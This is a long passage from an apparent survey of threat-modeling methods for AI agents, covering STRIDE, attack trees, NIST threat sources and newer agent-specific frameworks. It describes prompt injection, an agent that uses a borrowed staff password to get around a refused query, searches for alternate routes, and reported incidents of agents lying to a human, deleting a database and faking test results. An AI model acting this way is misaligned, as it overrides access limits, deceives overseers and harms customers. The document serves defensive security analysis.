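Comparing thousands of generated threats with a reference list by hand takes too long, so researchers often automate it. Mollaeefar and colleagues used a language model that converts sentences into numbers to match threats with similar meanings. Pourhanifeh and colleagues marked every answer themselves to keep errors by a grading model out of the scores, and limited their test to six threats so they could do this.

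Automatic scoring can distort a comparison even when it is usually right. Suppose the scorer recognises a share s of the threats that a tool really found, and wrongly gives credit for a share f of those it missed. If the tool's true recall is r, then

measured recall = s × r + f × (1 − r)

With s = 0.9 and f = 0.2, a tool with a true recall of 0.4 scores 0.48, and one with a true recall of 0.8 scores 0.76, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.40 to 0.28. A tool that produces longer lists also gives the scorer more chances to find a false match, which raises f for that tool alone. Jedrzejewski and colleagues warn that language models tend to prefer text written by other language models, which could also bias the scores.

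The usual reply is to have people check a sample. The check should be blind, meaning that experts see pairs of threats in a uniform format, without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them or how the scorer judged them. The experts' verdicts give estimates of s and f, and the researchers can then correct the score:

r = (measured recall − f) / (s − f)

Each tool needs its own sample because f can differ between tools. Two experts should also independently mark some of the same pairs, because a correction based on the experts' verdicts is only as reliable as their agreement with each other.

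## Whether the methods can represent an agent as a threat source

If a method's notation cannot represent a kind of threat, pooling lists from several analysts, or from several runs of a language model, does little to help find it. An agent that itself causes harm could be one such threat, because STRIDE and attack trees date from a time when a program did what its developers had written or what an intruder made it do.

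### One harm with three sources

Suppose the office agent sends a customer the address and order history of a neighbour. This is threat 4 in the STRIDE table, and it could come about in at least three ways:

1. An outsider supplies the goal. A stranger signs up as a customer and sends an e-mail whose text tells the agent to put the neighbour's record in its reply. This is a prompt injection.
2. The owner specifies the goal badly. A staff member tells the agent to leave no question about a late delivery unanswered. A customer asks in good faith why the neighbour's parcel came first, and the agent answers from the neighbour's record.
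3. Training has left the agent with a goal nobody intended. The staff member's task is well worded and forbids the use of other customers' data. But training rewarded the model for finished tasks, and it learned to finish them even when a rule stands in the way. The record store refuses the agent's query, so the agent logs in with a staff password that someone once pasted into a task.

Each case needs a different remedy. The company can address the injected instruction by limiting what an e-mail can trigger, and the bad task by rewording it. Rewording does not address the goal left by training, because in that case the task already contained the right rule.

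*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes versions of all three. In its example of goal hijacking, an agent summarising an e-mail thread finds an instruction in one message to forward the thread to all contacts. Reward hacking, in which an agent maximises its measured score by unintended means, resembles the badly worded task. In goal misgeneralization, an agent pursues a goal that was correct in training but produces the wrong behaviour in use.

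Chu's scheme for describing adversaries has no natural place for reward hacking or goal misgeneralization. The scheme allows an adversary's position to be external, semi-trusted or in the supply chain, but for these two Chu enters "None", which the scheme does not define. Chu's table of six kinds of actor includes other agents but not the agent under analysis.

### Where STRIDE has a place for each case

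With STRIDE per element, the analyst asks what someone could do to each part of the system. Shostack defines elevation of privilege, for instance, as "allowing someone to do something they're not authorized to do" (reproduced in course material from Rose-Hulman, an engineering college). The analyst has to decide who "someone" is. Hernan and colleagues begin their guide by telling designers to consider how an intruder might attack, so most readers will probably think of an outsider.

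| Source of the harm | Pairs that cover it | What the analyst must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Injected instruction | Elevation of privilege at the agent, information disclosure on flow 2 | Text in an e-mail can work as an instruction |
| Badly worded task | Information disclosure on flow 2 | A genuine task from a genuine employee can cause harm |
| Goal left by training | Spoofing of the staff member, information disclosure at the records and on flow 2 | The one using the password may be the agent |

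An analyst who works through all 31 pairs may therefore list the leak whatever its source, but the right defence depends on the source. An analyst who considers only strangers might require new customers to prove their identity, which would not prevent a leak caused by the badly worded task or the goal left by training.

The badly worded task is the hardest to find this way. The two questions about the staff member concern impersonation and denial of actions, and the three about flow 3, which carries the task, concern people who alter, read or block the message. None of these covers an unaltered task from a real employee. If the agent had instead closed the customers' questions by inventing delivery dates, no pair would clearly cover the harm, since nothing leaks and everyone acts within their authority.

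Repudiation is an exception to the pattern. In three of the 31 pairs, the analyst treats the element itself as the possible culprit, asking whether the customer, the staff member or the agent could deny having done something. The Rose-Hulman material notes that a denial can be honest or false, and that the evidence is what matters. If the office agent reports that it used only permitted records, the company needs a log that the agent cannot write to, whether the report is a lie or a mistake.

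### Where an attack tree has a place

The tree for stolen records contains the injected instruction as branch C, the cheapest attack for an outsider at $600. It also contains the route that the agent takes with the password, although the analyst may not notice. That route is branch B, taking the records straight from the store, which costs an outsider $6,000. Step B1 costs the agent nothing because it is already on the company's network, and B2 costs nothing because the password is in its input. With the agent as the attacker, the root therefore costs $0. Requiring a staff member to approve replies would then raise the cost of branch C but not the cost of the root.

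The tree has the right steps, and the analyst has to supply the attacker. The root is supposed to be the attacker's goal, but this agent is trying to finish a task and leaks the company's records as a side effect. A tree with "finish the task" at its root would consist mostly of ordinary work. Since nobody intended the leak, the analyst can't be expected to know to put it at the root instead. Money is also a poor measure of what limits an agent, so the labels "possible" and "impossible", which attack trees can also carry, would work better than costs.

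The badly worded task has no attacker. An analyst can still put the unwanted event, "a customer receives another customer's data", at the root of an attack tree and ask what could lead to it, intentionally or not. This turns the attack tree into a fault tree, which safety engineers use for equipment failures. The AND and OR nodes work as before, but the analyst needs probabilities instead of an attacker's costs. STPA, a hazard analysis method, also starts from harms and needs no attacker.

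### Redrawing the agent

Defenders of the existing methods can reply that an analyst does not have to draw the agent as a trusted process. The analyst could instead draw it as an external entity. External entities represent things outside the designers' control, which arguably include an agent whose choices nobody can fully predict.

The simplest version of this change, treating the agent as an external entity instead of a process, makes the analysis less thorough. Analysts ask six questions about a process but only two about an external entity, so the count for the office agent falls from 31 pairs to 27. One of the four lost questions is elevation of privilege at the agent, which covered prompt injection.

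A better version adds a component. The agent, like a person, may now reach the data store only through a process, so the analyst adds a gateway, an ordinary program that carries out the agent's requests and passes its messages on. Each of the six flows now has two stages, one on either side of the gateway:

| Element | Number | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| External entities (customer, staff member, agent) | 3 | 6 |
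| Process (gateway) | 1 | 6 |
| Data store | 1 | 3 |
| Data flows | 12 | 36 |
| Total | 17 | 51 |

By examining 20 more pairs, the analyst can ask whether the agent could get the gateway to do something the agent has no right to do. The question applies both to an agent that follows a stranger's instruction and to one with an unintended goal. One defence is for the gateway to check every request. Both the question and the check still miss the badly worded task if it gives the agent a right to the records it then misuses.

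Alternatively, the analyst can leave the diagram unchanged and treat the agent as an insider, going through the tree and the STRIDE pairs as if a new employee with the agent's access had turned against the company. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends something similar for ordinary systems. It warns that STRIDE may miss design flaws that an analyst can find only by thinking like an attacker.

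So the notations can represent an agent as a threat source, but their procedures don't prompt anyone to do it. No published experiment appears to have measured how often analysts redraw the agent unprompted. The habits of specialists suggest that many would not. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a review of attacks on agentic systems, defines five classes of adversary:

- outside attackers with no special access
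- providers of malicious content
- supply-chain attackers
- insiders and developers
- compromised services

All five are people or outside services. The agent appears as something they attack or misuse.

### Ten routes to the same harm

Whether an analyst lists the agent as a threat source matters mainly if the agent is goal-directed, rather than just another component that could fail. A goal-directed agent selects actions by whether they advance an objective and finds other routes when one is blocked.

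Suppose there are ten routes by which a customer's data could leave the company, and that each leads to a leak by accident with a probability of 0.01 a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 0.096

or 9.6%. Closing one route lowers it to 1 − 0.99⁹, or 8.6%. Each further closure lowers the risk by about another percentage point, so a company that fixes threats one at a time makes steady progress.

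Suppose an agent is looking for a way to get the data out, perhaps because its task seems to require it, and has a 50% chance of finding and using each open route.

| Open routes | Leak by accident | Leak when the agent searches |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 8.6% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 75.0% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 50.0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

Closing five of the ten routes halves the accidental risk but barely slows the agent's search. With nine closed, the agent still succeeds half the time. What matters is which routes the agent can find, and these may include some the analyst did not list.

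The last column applies only if the agent is searching. If one agent in a hundred ever searches, the overall risk from search with ten open routes is about 1%, far below the 9.6% from accidents. However, goal-direction makes a partial defence less effective, since closing five of the routes still leaves a 0.97% risk from search.

A refused attempt can also serve as a warning. Suppose the agent tries the ten routes in random order and every open one works. If the agent is allowed to keep trying, a single open route is enough for a leak. If the company halts it for review at the first refusal, closing five routes halves the risk, because the first attempt then fails half the time.

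The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described this behaviour in human attackers in its 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, which calls it threat shifting. Adversaries respond to a defence by changing their timing, their target, the resources they spend or their method, and the more sophisticated ones tend to take the path of least resistance. An agent could make all four changes. After a refused query, it might try again later, look for the same address in another record, spend more steps on the problem or use the password. Chu similarly reasons that a rational adversary will choose whichever layer of an agentic system has no defence.

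An attack tree that models the right attacker captures threat shifting well, because an OR node takes the value of its easiest remaining branch. A list of STRIDE threats does not capture it, because the list gets shorter with every fix. That represents accidental risk fairly but is misleading if something is searching for a way through.

### Threat sources in NIST's guide

NIST separates threat sources from the events they cause and notes that different sources can cause the same event. A server may go offline because of an attack, a malicious administrator, an administrator's error, a hardware fault or a power failure. NIST's guide sorts sources into four types.

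| Type | Who or what | What the analyst rates | Example for the office agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Individuals, groups, organisations, states | Capability, intent, targeting | The stranger who sends the injected instruction |
| Accidental | People who make errors in everyday work | Range of effects | The staff member who words the task badly |
| Structural | Equipment, environmental controls or software that fails | Range of effects | A full disk that stops the agent |
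| Environmental | Disasters and outages outside the organisation's control | Range of effects | A power cut |

This provides a category for the badly worded task, which STRIDE does not. A goal the agent acquired in training fits less well. The guide's glossary limits adversaries to individuals, groups, organisations and governments. That leaves the structural type, which covers software, but the guide attributes structural failures to ageing, resource depletion or other conditions beyond normal operating limits. An agent that logs in with a borrowed password may be operating within those limits, so it may not fit this type either.

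If analysts classify the agent as an adversary, they estimate likelihood from its intent, capability and targeting, and expect threat shifting, meaning that it will change its approach in response to defences. For the other types, they estimate likelihood from past frequency and similar data, and the definition gives them no reason to expect the source to respond to a defence. An analyst who classifies the agent under structural failures would therefore credit the company with a full percentage point for closing one of the ten routes.

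NIST offers its four types of threat source as a starting point and tells organisations to adapt them. A company could add a fifth type for goal-directed software and rate the software's capability and access without rating its intent.

### Anti-goals

Requirements engineers, who work out what a system should do, modeled intent long before agents existed. In *Elaborating Security Requirements by Construction of Intentional Anti-Models* (2004), van Lamsweerde extended a method that arranges a system's goals in a tree. He added a second tree for the attacker's goals, which he called anti-goals.

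The method already had a way to find obstacles, which are conditions that could stop the system from meeting a goal. He considered it too weak for deliberate attacks because it left out attackers' aims and abilities and the weaknesses they could exploit. His example was a system for preventing air traffic collisions. An ordinary analysis might miss the possibility of several aircraft hitting buildings at almost the same time, or dismiss it as extremely unlikely. An analysis that included terrorists and their aims might reach a very different conclusion.

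Applied to the office agent, the procedure has six steps:

1. Negate a security goal. "No customer learns another customer's data" becomes the anti-goal "a customer learns another customer's data".
2. Ask who could benefit. The obvious answers are a burglar or a nosy neighbour, but the analyst can also consider the agent.
3. Ask why they would want this. For the agent, the answer might be "to answer the customer's question" and, above that, "to finish the task".
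4. Ask how they could achieve it, until every branch ends in something the attacker can do or in a weakness of the software. Here the agent can log in with a password, and the weakness is that passwords appear in the text of tasks.
5. Work out what the attacker can observe and control.
6. Match the attacker's steps to abilities such as searching, eavesdropping or impersonation.

The third step asks the analyst to identify the agent's goal, which neither STRIDE nor an attack tree prompts them to do. This is useful even when the goal isn't malicious. Once the analyst has written down "finish the task", they can look for other harmful ways the agent might reach that goal, such as telling an approver that the neighbour has given consent.

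The ordinary goal tree can also represent the badly worded task. When analysts divide a goal into subgoals, achieving all the subgoals should be enough to achieve the goal. "Every question gets an answer" is not enough to achieve "customers get good service and their data stays private", so the staff member's task fails this check before analysts consider any attacker.

In the main worked example, on internet banking, the method revealed a way around the limit that banks commonly place on how many PINs someone can try on one account. A thief can instead try the same PIN on many account numbers.

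Other researchers had already reported that attack, however, so the example shows that the method can reproduce a known result, but not necessarily that it can find new ones. The original goal method had been used in more than 25 industrial projects, but van Lamsweerde had tried the version with anti-goals in only four case studies. None of those case studies measured recall or agreement between analysts.

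The method also defines attackers as malicious agents in the system's surroundings, and its fifth step separates what they control from the software under attack. An agent with an unintended goal would be both an attacker and part of that software, so the analyst would have to separate the model from the rest of the software, much as the gateway does in the redrawn DFD.

### Every actor as a suspect

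A year earlier, *Security and Privacy Requirements Analysis within a Social Setting*, by Liu, Yu and Mylopoulos, proposed a method that treats software as a possible attacker from the start. The method uses i*, a modeling language that shows which actors, human or machine, depend on which others and for what.

In one method of attacker analysis, the analyst presumes every actor "guilty until proven innocent" and imagines, for each one, an attacker with the same abilities, access and relationships. In an example about a health information system, a family doctor with access to patient data becomes an attacker who sells it. The analyst treats software agents the same way. An agent can do harm when a malicious person uses it, or when it misunderstands instructions, carries them out improperly or does things the user never intended.

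For each thing that others depend on the actor for, the analyst then asks whether the actor could do something those others do not want. The analyst also follows the consequences along the chain of dependencies. In the health example, an insurer's misconduct reaches a patient through the hospital's software, a home computer and a handheld device. The office agent is an actor, so the analyst would examine it in turn and find all three cases without having to decide to redraw the diagram.

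The notation also records how much freedom an actor has. An actor may choose its own way to the result in a goal dependency, but must follow prescribed steps in a task dependency. The office agent has a goal dependency when a staff member tells it to deal with complaints about late deliveries, and a task dependency when it has to fill in a fixed form. A company could use this distinction to find where an agent has unnecessary freedom.

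Liu and colleagues wrote that software agents may do forbidden things on behalf of the people manipulating them, but they did not foresee software with aims of its own. Van Lamsweerde also criticised their method for leaving attackers' malicious goals out of the model. An analyst can use the method to identify the agent as a suspect and work out what it could reach, but not which routes it is likely to look for. A paper exercise on a health system is weak evidence that the method would find more threats than STRIDE. Treating every actor as a suspect could produce a very long list of threats, and nobody appears to have measured its precision.

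### The agentic insider threat

Chu calls an agent with an unintended goal an "agentic insider threat". This threat involves no outside adversary. Chu compares the agent to an employee who has sincerely absorbed a slightly wrong version of the company's goals, passes every check and does good work until an unusual situation arises. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), another survey, also includes both kinds of source, listing goal hijacking by an adversary alongside "strategic and deceptive misalignment", in which an agent breaks its constraints while hiding or delaying the behaviour.

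Two of Chu's arguments are weaker than they look. Chu writes that no test before deployment can detect an agentic insider, but this follows from the definition, which covers only agents that behave correctly under test. An agent whose unintended goal shows up in testing is also a threat, though an easier one to deal with. As evidence, Chu cites an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which models misbehaved when a trigger appeared, even after safety training. The researchers had deliberately trained the models to do this, so the experiment shows that such behaviour can survive safety training, but not how often ordinary training produces it.

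*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) uses "insider" more broadly. It starts from the US government's definition, under which an insider uses authorised access to do harm "wittingly or unwittingly". On that definition, the office agent is an insider in all three cases, whatever its intentions. The paper argues that existing insider programmes leave a gap because most define an insider as a person. It also acknowledges that misbehaviour in controlled adversarial tests may not carry over to normal use.

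The idea has some support among practitioners. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. Threat modeling for AI systems that attack the infrastructure they run on ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness but was not among the ten most important priorities.

### Shostack's objection

Shostack's *PHANTOM-B* (2026), a checklist of eight threats to systems that call language models, includes anthropomorphization, which means attributing human traits or intent to a model. He gives calling AI "agentic" as an example. He argues that people who think of a model as a thinking being expect it to feel guilt and to obey when told not to do something. A designer might then rely on an instruction in the prompt where the system needs an access control. In a conference talk, as summarized in *Threat Modeling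 LLMs* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2026), he complains that people treat a token generator as if it had a model of right and wrong, or of user and attacker.

Part of this dispute is about words. Shostack accepts that a model can take harmful actions nobody ordered, but he classifies them as over-reliance, and he warns that a model with full control of a machine can do anything to it. Chu and Shostack agree that a model's account of its own reasoning is poor evidence of what it did. Either position is a reason to keep a log the agent cannot alter and to put controls outside the model. The gateway in the redrawn diagram works the same way whether the analyst calls the agent an insider or a token generator.

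Either choice of words can still mislead an analyst. An analyst who pictures the office agent as a resentful employee may look for revenge or greed and miss an agent that leaks data just to finish a task. The same analyst may also trust warnings and appeals that would deter a person. An analyst who pictures the agent as a faulty component may treat each leak as an isolated failure, close the route it used and expect the risk to fall by a tenth.

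An analyst can judge from the agent's behaviour whether it will find another route, without settling what a model feels. People expect a chess program to switch plans when an opponent blocks one, without supposing that it is ambitious. The company can give the office agent a task, close the route it used and repeat the task. If the agent stops or reports the problem, the accidental column of the ten-route table is the better guide. If it often finds another way, the analyst should plan for threat shifting, whatever the cause.

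Such a test also gives an estimate of likelihood that analysts can rarely get for human adversaries, because they can't put the same person through the same situation hundreds of times. If the agent never works around the block in 300 independent runs, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate under those conditions is below about 1%. Chu's warning applies here, because an agent may meet situations in use that no test included. Chu also describes agents whose behaviour drifts as they accumulate experience in memory, and cites simulations in which large changes appeared after roughly 1,000 interactions. A test result from launch day could therefore be out of date within weeks at a busy company, even if nobody has changed the model, the task or the diagram.

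## Extensions of threat modeling for agents

An analyst using STRIDE or an attack tree has to notice what is different about an agent without help from the method. Since early 2025, researchers and practitioners have published extensions to help. Some add threat categories, while others divide the agent into layers, add a few prompts for its language model, or trace whole attacks as scenarios.

### New categories

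*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) makes the smallest change, adding a class to STRIDE, labeled A, for attacks specific to AI agents. The class includes prompt injection, unsafe use of tools, reasoning subversion (steering the agent's reasoning off course) and context poisoning (planting false material in what the agent reads or remembers). For the office agent, this adds one question about the agent itself, so the analyst examines 32 pairs instead of 31. The analyst no longer has to know about prompt injection beforehand, because it is on the checklist.

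ASTRIDE is also a program that has three image-reading models each list the threats in a diagram, then uses a language model to merge their lists.

*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) keeps STRIDE's six threat types and redefines each one for AI systems. (Mauri and Damiani published a different method under the same name in 2021.) *Securing Agentic AI* (Narajala and Narayan, 2025) introduces a new list of nine threats, ATFAA (Advanced Threat Framework for Autonomous AI Agents), and matches each one to STRIDE.

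| STRIDE type | STRIDE-AI | ATFAA |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Impersonating a trusted model service | T6: spoofing identities; T7: exploiting people's trust in the agent |
| Tampering | Poisoning the training data or the model | T1: steering the agent's reasoning; T2: corrupting its objective; T3: poisoning its memory |
| Repudiation | Losing track of where an output came from | T9: hiding who did what |
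| Information disclosure | Extracting training data from the model | T3, in part |
| Denial of service | Exhausting computing resources | T5: the same; T8: flooding the people who review the agent |
| Elevation of privilege | Bypassing the model's safety training | T4: getting the agent to take unauthorised actions |

T8 is useful for analyzing the office agent. In the attack tree for stolen records, tricking the staff member who approves replies cost the attacker $6,500. An attacker who first sends hundreds of harmless requests might wear the approver down and make that step much cheaper.

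Both lists work better as additions to STRIDE than as replacements for it. STRIDE-AI defines information disclosure as extracting training data from the model. The neighbour's address comes from the customer records, so an analyst using only this definition could miss the leak.

OWASP, a nonprofit organisation that publishes free security guidance, has longer lists. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) describes 17 threats and sorts them under six yes-or-no questions:

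1. Does the agent work out its own steps towards a goal? (3 threats)
2. Does it rely on stored memory? (2)
3. Does it act through tools or outside services? (6)
4. Does the system rely on authentication? (1)
5. Does the agent need people to be involved? (2)
6. Do several agents interact? (3)

For the office agent, the answers to the first, third, fourth and fifth questions are yes, which leaves 12 threats to consider. If the agent keeps notes between tasks, the second question adds memory poisoning and false information that the agent reinforces by rereading its own output. The analyst can skip the last three threats.

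*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced a shorter OWASP list in the same month. Its ten risks run from agent goal hijacking to rogue agents.

### New layers

MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome) changes how the analyst divides the system, using seven layers that each have their own list of threats. Huang (2025) presented it in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The table maps the office agent onto these layers.

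| Layer | Part of the office agent | One of the listed threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model | A hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour |
| 2. Data operations | The customer records | Altered data |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The code library that connects the model to e-mail and records | Malicious code in the library |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The servers | An intruder who moves from one machine to others |
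| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests and logs | Customer details that leak through the logs |
| 6. Security and compliance | An AI filter for incoming e-mail, if there is one | An e-mail worded to get past the filter |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | The agent as customers and staff use it | A stranger who gets the agent to misuse its tools |

The data flow diagram showed the agent as a single process. The layers separate the model, the library and the servers, which come from different suppliers and fail in different ways.

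An analysis has six steps. The analyst:

1. divides the system into the layers and defines each agent's capabilities, goals and interactions
2. works through the list for each layer
3. looks for threats that cross layers
4. rates the threats by likelihood and impact
5. plans defences
6. puts them in place and keeps watching for new threats

The third step is MAESTRO's main addition to a plain checklist. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure and plants false data in the agent's store, which corrupts the next version of the model. For the office agent, an intruder on the server (layer 4) could write an instruction into a customer's record (layer 2), and the agent could follow it when it next answers that customer (layer 7). An analyst who finishes each layer before starting the next could list the break-in and the altered record without connecting them to the agent's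 reply.

Some threats also recur across layers. Huang lists 50 threats by layer and another five that cross layers, and denial of service appears in four of the seven layers. Seven overlapping lists could produce many duplicates, as the STRIDE table seems to have done in the 2018 student experiment.

### New prompts

PHANTOM-B, Shostack's checklist for systems that call language models, leaves STRIDE as it is. The analyst uses STRIDE on the whole system and then asks eight more questions about the parts that contain a language model. The office agent has one such part, so the analyst has 31 pairs and eight prompts:

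- **Prompt injection:** Could a customer's e-mail give the agent orders?
- **Hallucination:** What happens if the agent invents a delivery date?
- **Anthropomorphization:** Does the company expect the agent to obey "never reveal another customer's data" as a conscientious employee would?
- **Non-explainability:** If one customer gets a refund and another doesn't, can the company explain why?
- **Training issues:** Could the model have learned from bad data, planted or accidental?
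- **Over-reliance:** Which replies go out without anyone reading them?
- **Missing security engineering:** Has the company done the ordinary work, such as access controls on the records?
- **Biases:** Do customers who write in poor English get worse answers?

The second prompt fills a real gap, since none of the 31 STRIDE pairs clearly covers invented delivery dates.

Shostack intends the items as prompts rather than categories, so a team that finds a threat doesn't have to decide which item it belongs to. This could spare teams the arguments that took up time at the vehicle companies over whether a threat was spoofing or tampering. He also leaves out defences, because they are changing faster than the threats.

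### New scenarios

The fourth approach starts from a complete attack. Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, argues that reviewing an agentic system one component at a time can miss attacks in which every component works as designed. His example is EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant that required no click from the victim. A reviewer could pass every component because the mailbox checks who has access, a filter screens retrieved text and each tool checks permissions, yet the attack runs through all of them.

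Schneider therefore has analysts trace each attack through five zones: inputs, planning and reasoning, tools, memory, and communication between agents. Suppose the office agent keeps notes. A scenario might go like this:

1. A stranger writes that all queries from a certain address come from the delivery firm.
2. The agent accepts this as a fact.
3. It saves the fact as a note.
4. Weeks later, the stranger asks from that address where to leave the neighbour's parcel.
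5. The agent reads its note, looks up the neighbour's record and sends the address.

If the company later adds a second agent for refunds, the note could mislead that agent too.

The analyst then turns the most dangerous scenarios into attack trees. The five steps above are children of an AND node, so blocking any one of them stops this attack. For example, the company could prevent the agent from saving notes based on customers' e-mail. The analyst labels each step with an OWASP risk, chooses defences and asks what would happen if each defence failed or an attacker knew about it.

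A final check is whether the agent has what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": it can read private data, takes in text from people the company doesn't trust, and can send information out. The office agent has all three whenever it answers a customer. Schneider recommends removing one, for instance by letting the agent draft replies that only a staff member can send.

Schneider also checks defences against AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, and finds that as of July 2026 it did not require a way to shut off a compromised agent. A company that took its defences only from the standard could therefore omit the halt at the first refusal. The attack tree gives the company a reason to keep that defence, because the halt halved the risk from a searching agent in the ten-route example.

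### Agents with goals of their own

All these extensions cover an outsider who gives the agent a goal through prompt injection. They differ on whether the goal can also come from the agent's own training or a badly worded task.

| Extension | Closest entry | Where the harm comes from in that entry |
|---|---|---|
| ASTRIDE | Reasoning subversion, unsafe use of tools | An attacker |
| STRIDE-AI | Bypassing the model's safety training | An attacker |
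| ATFAA | Corruption and drift of the agent's objective | An attacker, for example through manipulated feedback |
| OWASP's 17 threats | Misaligned and deceptive behaviours | The agent or an attacker |
| OWASP's top ten | Rogue agents | The agent or an attacker |
| MAESTRO | Goal misalignment that spreads between agents | Unspecified, but the example is an attack |
| PHANTOM-B | Over-reliance | Any source |
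| Scenario-driven attack trees | The agent as a rogue | The agent |

The OWASP entry on misaligned and deceptive behaviours covers the agent more directly than the other categories do. Its summary includes misinterpreted goals and harmful strategies that agents can develop "without direct malicious input", so it covers both badly worded tasks and goals the agent acquired in training. In one example, an agent hired a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep programs out, and falsely claimed to have impaired vision.

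However, the document's longer description of the same threat begins with attackers who exploit prompt injection or an agent's tendency to bypass constraints. An analyst who reads only the longer description might again look for an outside attacker.

The two OWASP lists also use "rogue agent" differently. In the list of 17 threats, it means a malicious or compromised agent in a group of agents, so someone analysing the office agent would skip it at the sixth question. In the top ten, Sotiropoulos and colleagues associate the term with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes rogue agents as compromised or misaligned agents that appear legitimate. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes backups to reduce costs, which resembles the badly worded task.

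Even experts can classify the same event differently. A coding agent from Replit deleted a real database and produced false test results that hid the failure. OWASP lists the incident under supply chain attacks in the document on the 17 threats, while Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite it as an example of a rogue agent. If two analysts did the same, an experimenter who compared their threats by category would record a disagreement even though both had identified the same event.

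Huang names goal misalignment as a gap in older methods, but in his examples it results from attacks, such as poisoned data. MAESTRO's first step may be more useful here than its lists, because the analyst has to write down the agent's goals. Someone who writes "finish every task" for the office agent can then ask how else the agent might finish them, as in van Lamsweerde's method of anti-goals.

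Schneider goes furthest, telling analysts to treat every agent as a possible adversary with "two faces", one rogue and one hijacked. The analyst writes a one-sentence story for each adversary that states who it is, what it wants and what the impact would be. This format works well for a thief, but for the office agent it might produce "As the agent, I want to log in with a staff password, so that a customer learns a neighbour's address." That story presents the leak as the agent's goal, but the agent's goal is to finish its task, and the leak is a side effect. The analyst needs to record the goal and the impact separately, because the goal suggests which other routes the agent might take.

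Shostack rejects talk of a model's intentions, but his over-reliance prompt still covers the harm. The analyst asks what the model decides and controls, and for the office agent, the answer includes any password it can read. Nothing in the prompt would lead the analyst to expect the agent to try a second route when the first is blocked.

### What the developers tested

None of these publications reports what share of real threats analysts find with the extension, or compares those analysts with similar ones using plain STRIDE. The case study by Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz comes closest to an experiment. Their system, a chatbot built on Llama 3 8B, resembles the office agent. It answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' e-mail.

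The researchers used STRIDE-AI to identify prompt injection through e-mail as a likely threat. They then wrote 50 hostile prompts, ten in each of five categories, and ran each three times. Two reviewers judged whether the chatbot had left its role, revealed its instructions or produced forbidden content. The researchers then removed markup from incoming documents, put each e-mail between tags that marked it as data, and tested the chatbot again.

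| Type of attack | Success before the fixes | Success after the fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request to break the rules | 70% | 10% |
| Instruction split across parts of a message | 90% | 20% |
| Manipulated context | 80% | 15% |
| Escalating role-play | 85% | 20% |
| Instruction in a retrieved document | 75% | 10% |
| Overall | 80% | 15% |

The drop from 80% to 15% is good evidence that the fixes worked against these kinds of attack on this chatbot. The exact percentages are less certain, because each category had 30 runs and no whole number of successes out of 30 gives 85%, 75% or 15%. The figures are probably rounded.

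The drop doesn't show that the threat list was complete, because any threat left off the list would have gone untested. All five categories are ways of using text to make a model misbehave. If the list had omitted stolen backups, badly worded tasks and altered customer records, the researchers would still have run the same 50 prompts, applied the same fixes and measured the same drop.

The result also does not show that STRIDE-AI was needed to find the problem. Prompt injection was already at the top of OWASP's list of risks for language models, and a tester with that list might have chosen the same fixes. The researchers would have needed a separate list of the chatbot's flaws to test the method's completeness, and a second team working without the method to test its benefit. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that relying on a single sandbox case is a major limitation. They also plan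 a study with several assessors because their risk scores depend on individual judgment.

Bandara and colleagues conclude that ASTRIDE makes threat identification significantly more accurate, but they report neither precision nor recall. They trained its image-reading models on about 1,200 automatically generated records and set aside a sixth for testing. Their published evidence is training curves and sample outputs. In one sample, a model named one threat before training and three afterwards. The longer list may well be better, but a model trained on such labels will learn to name more of the labelled threats even if the labels are incomplete. The curves also show signs of overfitting, where a model fits its training examples better than new ones.

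The evidence for ATFAA is expert opinion. Narajala and Narayan reviewed the literature, examined past incidents and asked seven security and AI specialists to comment on a draft. They say they did not extensively test it against live systems. Their ratings of likelihood and detection difficulty are informal, and two of the ratings use grades that aren't on their scales.

The OWASP lists had far more reviewers. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report hundreds of contributors and thousands of comments, and they match most of the top ten threats to incidents. This is strong evidence that those threats are real, but weaker evidence that the lists are complete, because reviewers tend to comment on what a draft contains and incident records leave out threats that nobody has noticed. OWASP has also built deliberately vulnerable agents that demonstrate the threats on its lists. Researchers could use these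 agents to compare other methods, but testing the OWASP lists on them would be circular.

Huang's article on MAESTRO contains short illustrative scenarios but no test of the method. The community project agentic-threat-modeling has expanded MAESTRO into a playbook with case studies, including one on automated office processing.

Schneider's evidence is three invented scenarios and his experience from security reviews, a service he sells. He already knew about the EchoLeak attack when he wrote the STRIDE component review that misses it. He grants that an analyst who applied STRIDE to the whole attack path would find the problem. Shostack writes in *Why PHANTOM-B?* that he developed and validated PHANTOM-B with large cloud companies and financial institutions, but he gives no results.

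### Long lists and short ones

An analyst who adopted all of these extensions would have a lot of material to cover. The agentic-threat-modeling playbook alone has 47 numbered threats, 12 "blindspot vectors" and a ten-phase process. In a three-hour session like those at the truck maker, a team could spend about three minutes on each of the 59 threats and vectors. A one-hour session with PHANTOM-B would allow seven and a half minutes for each of its eight prompts.

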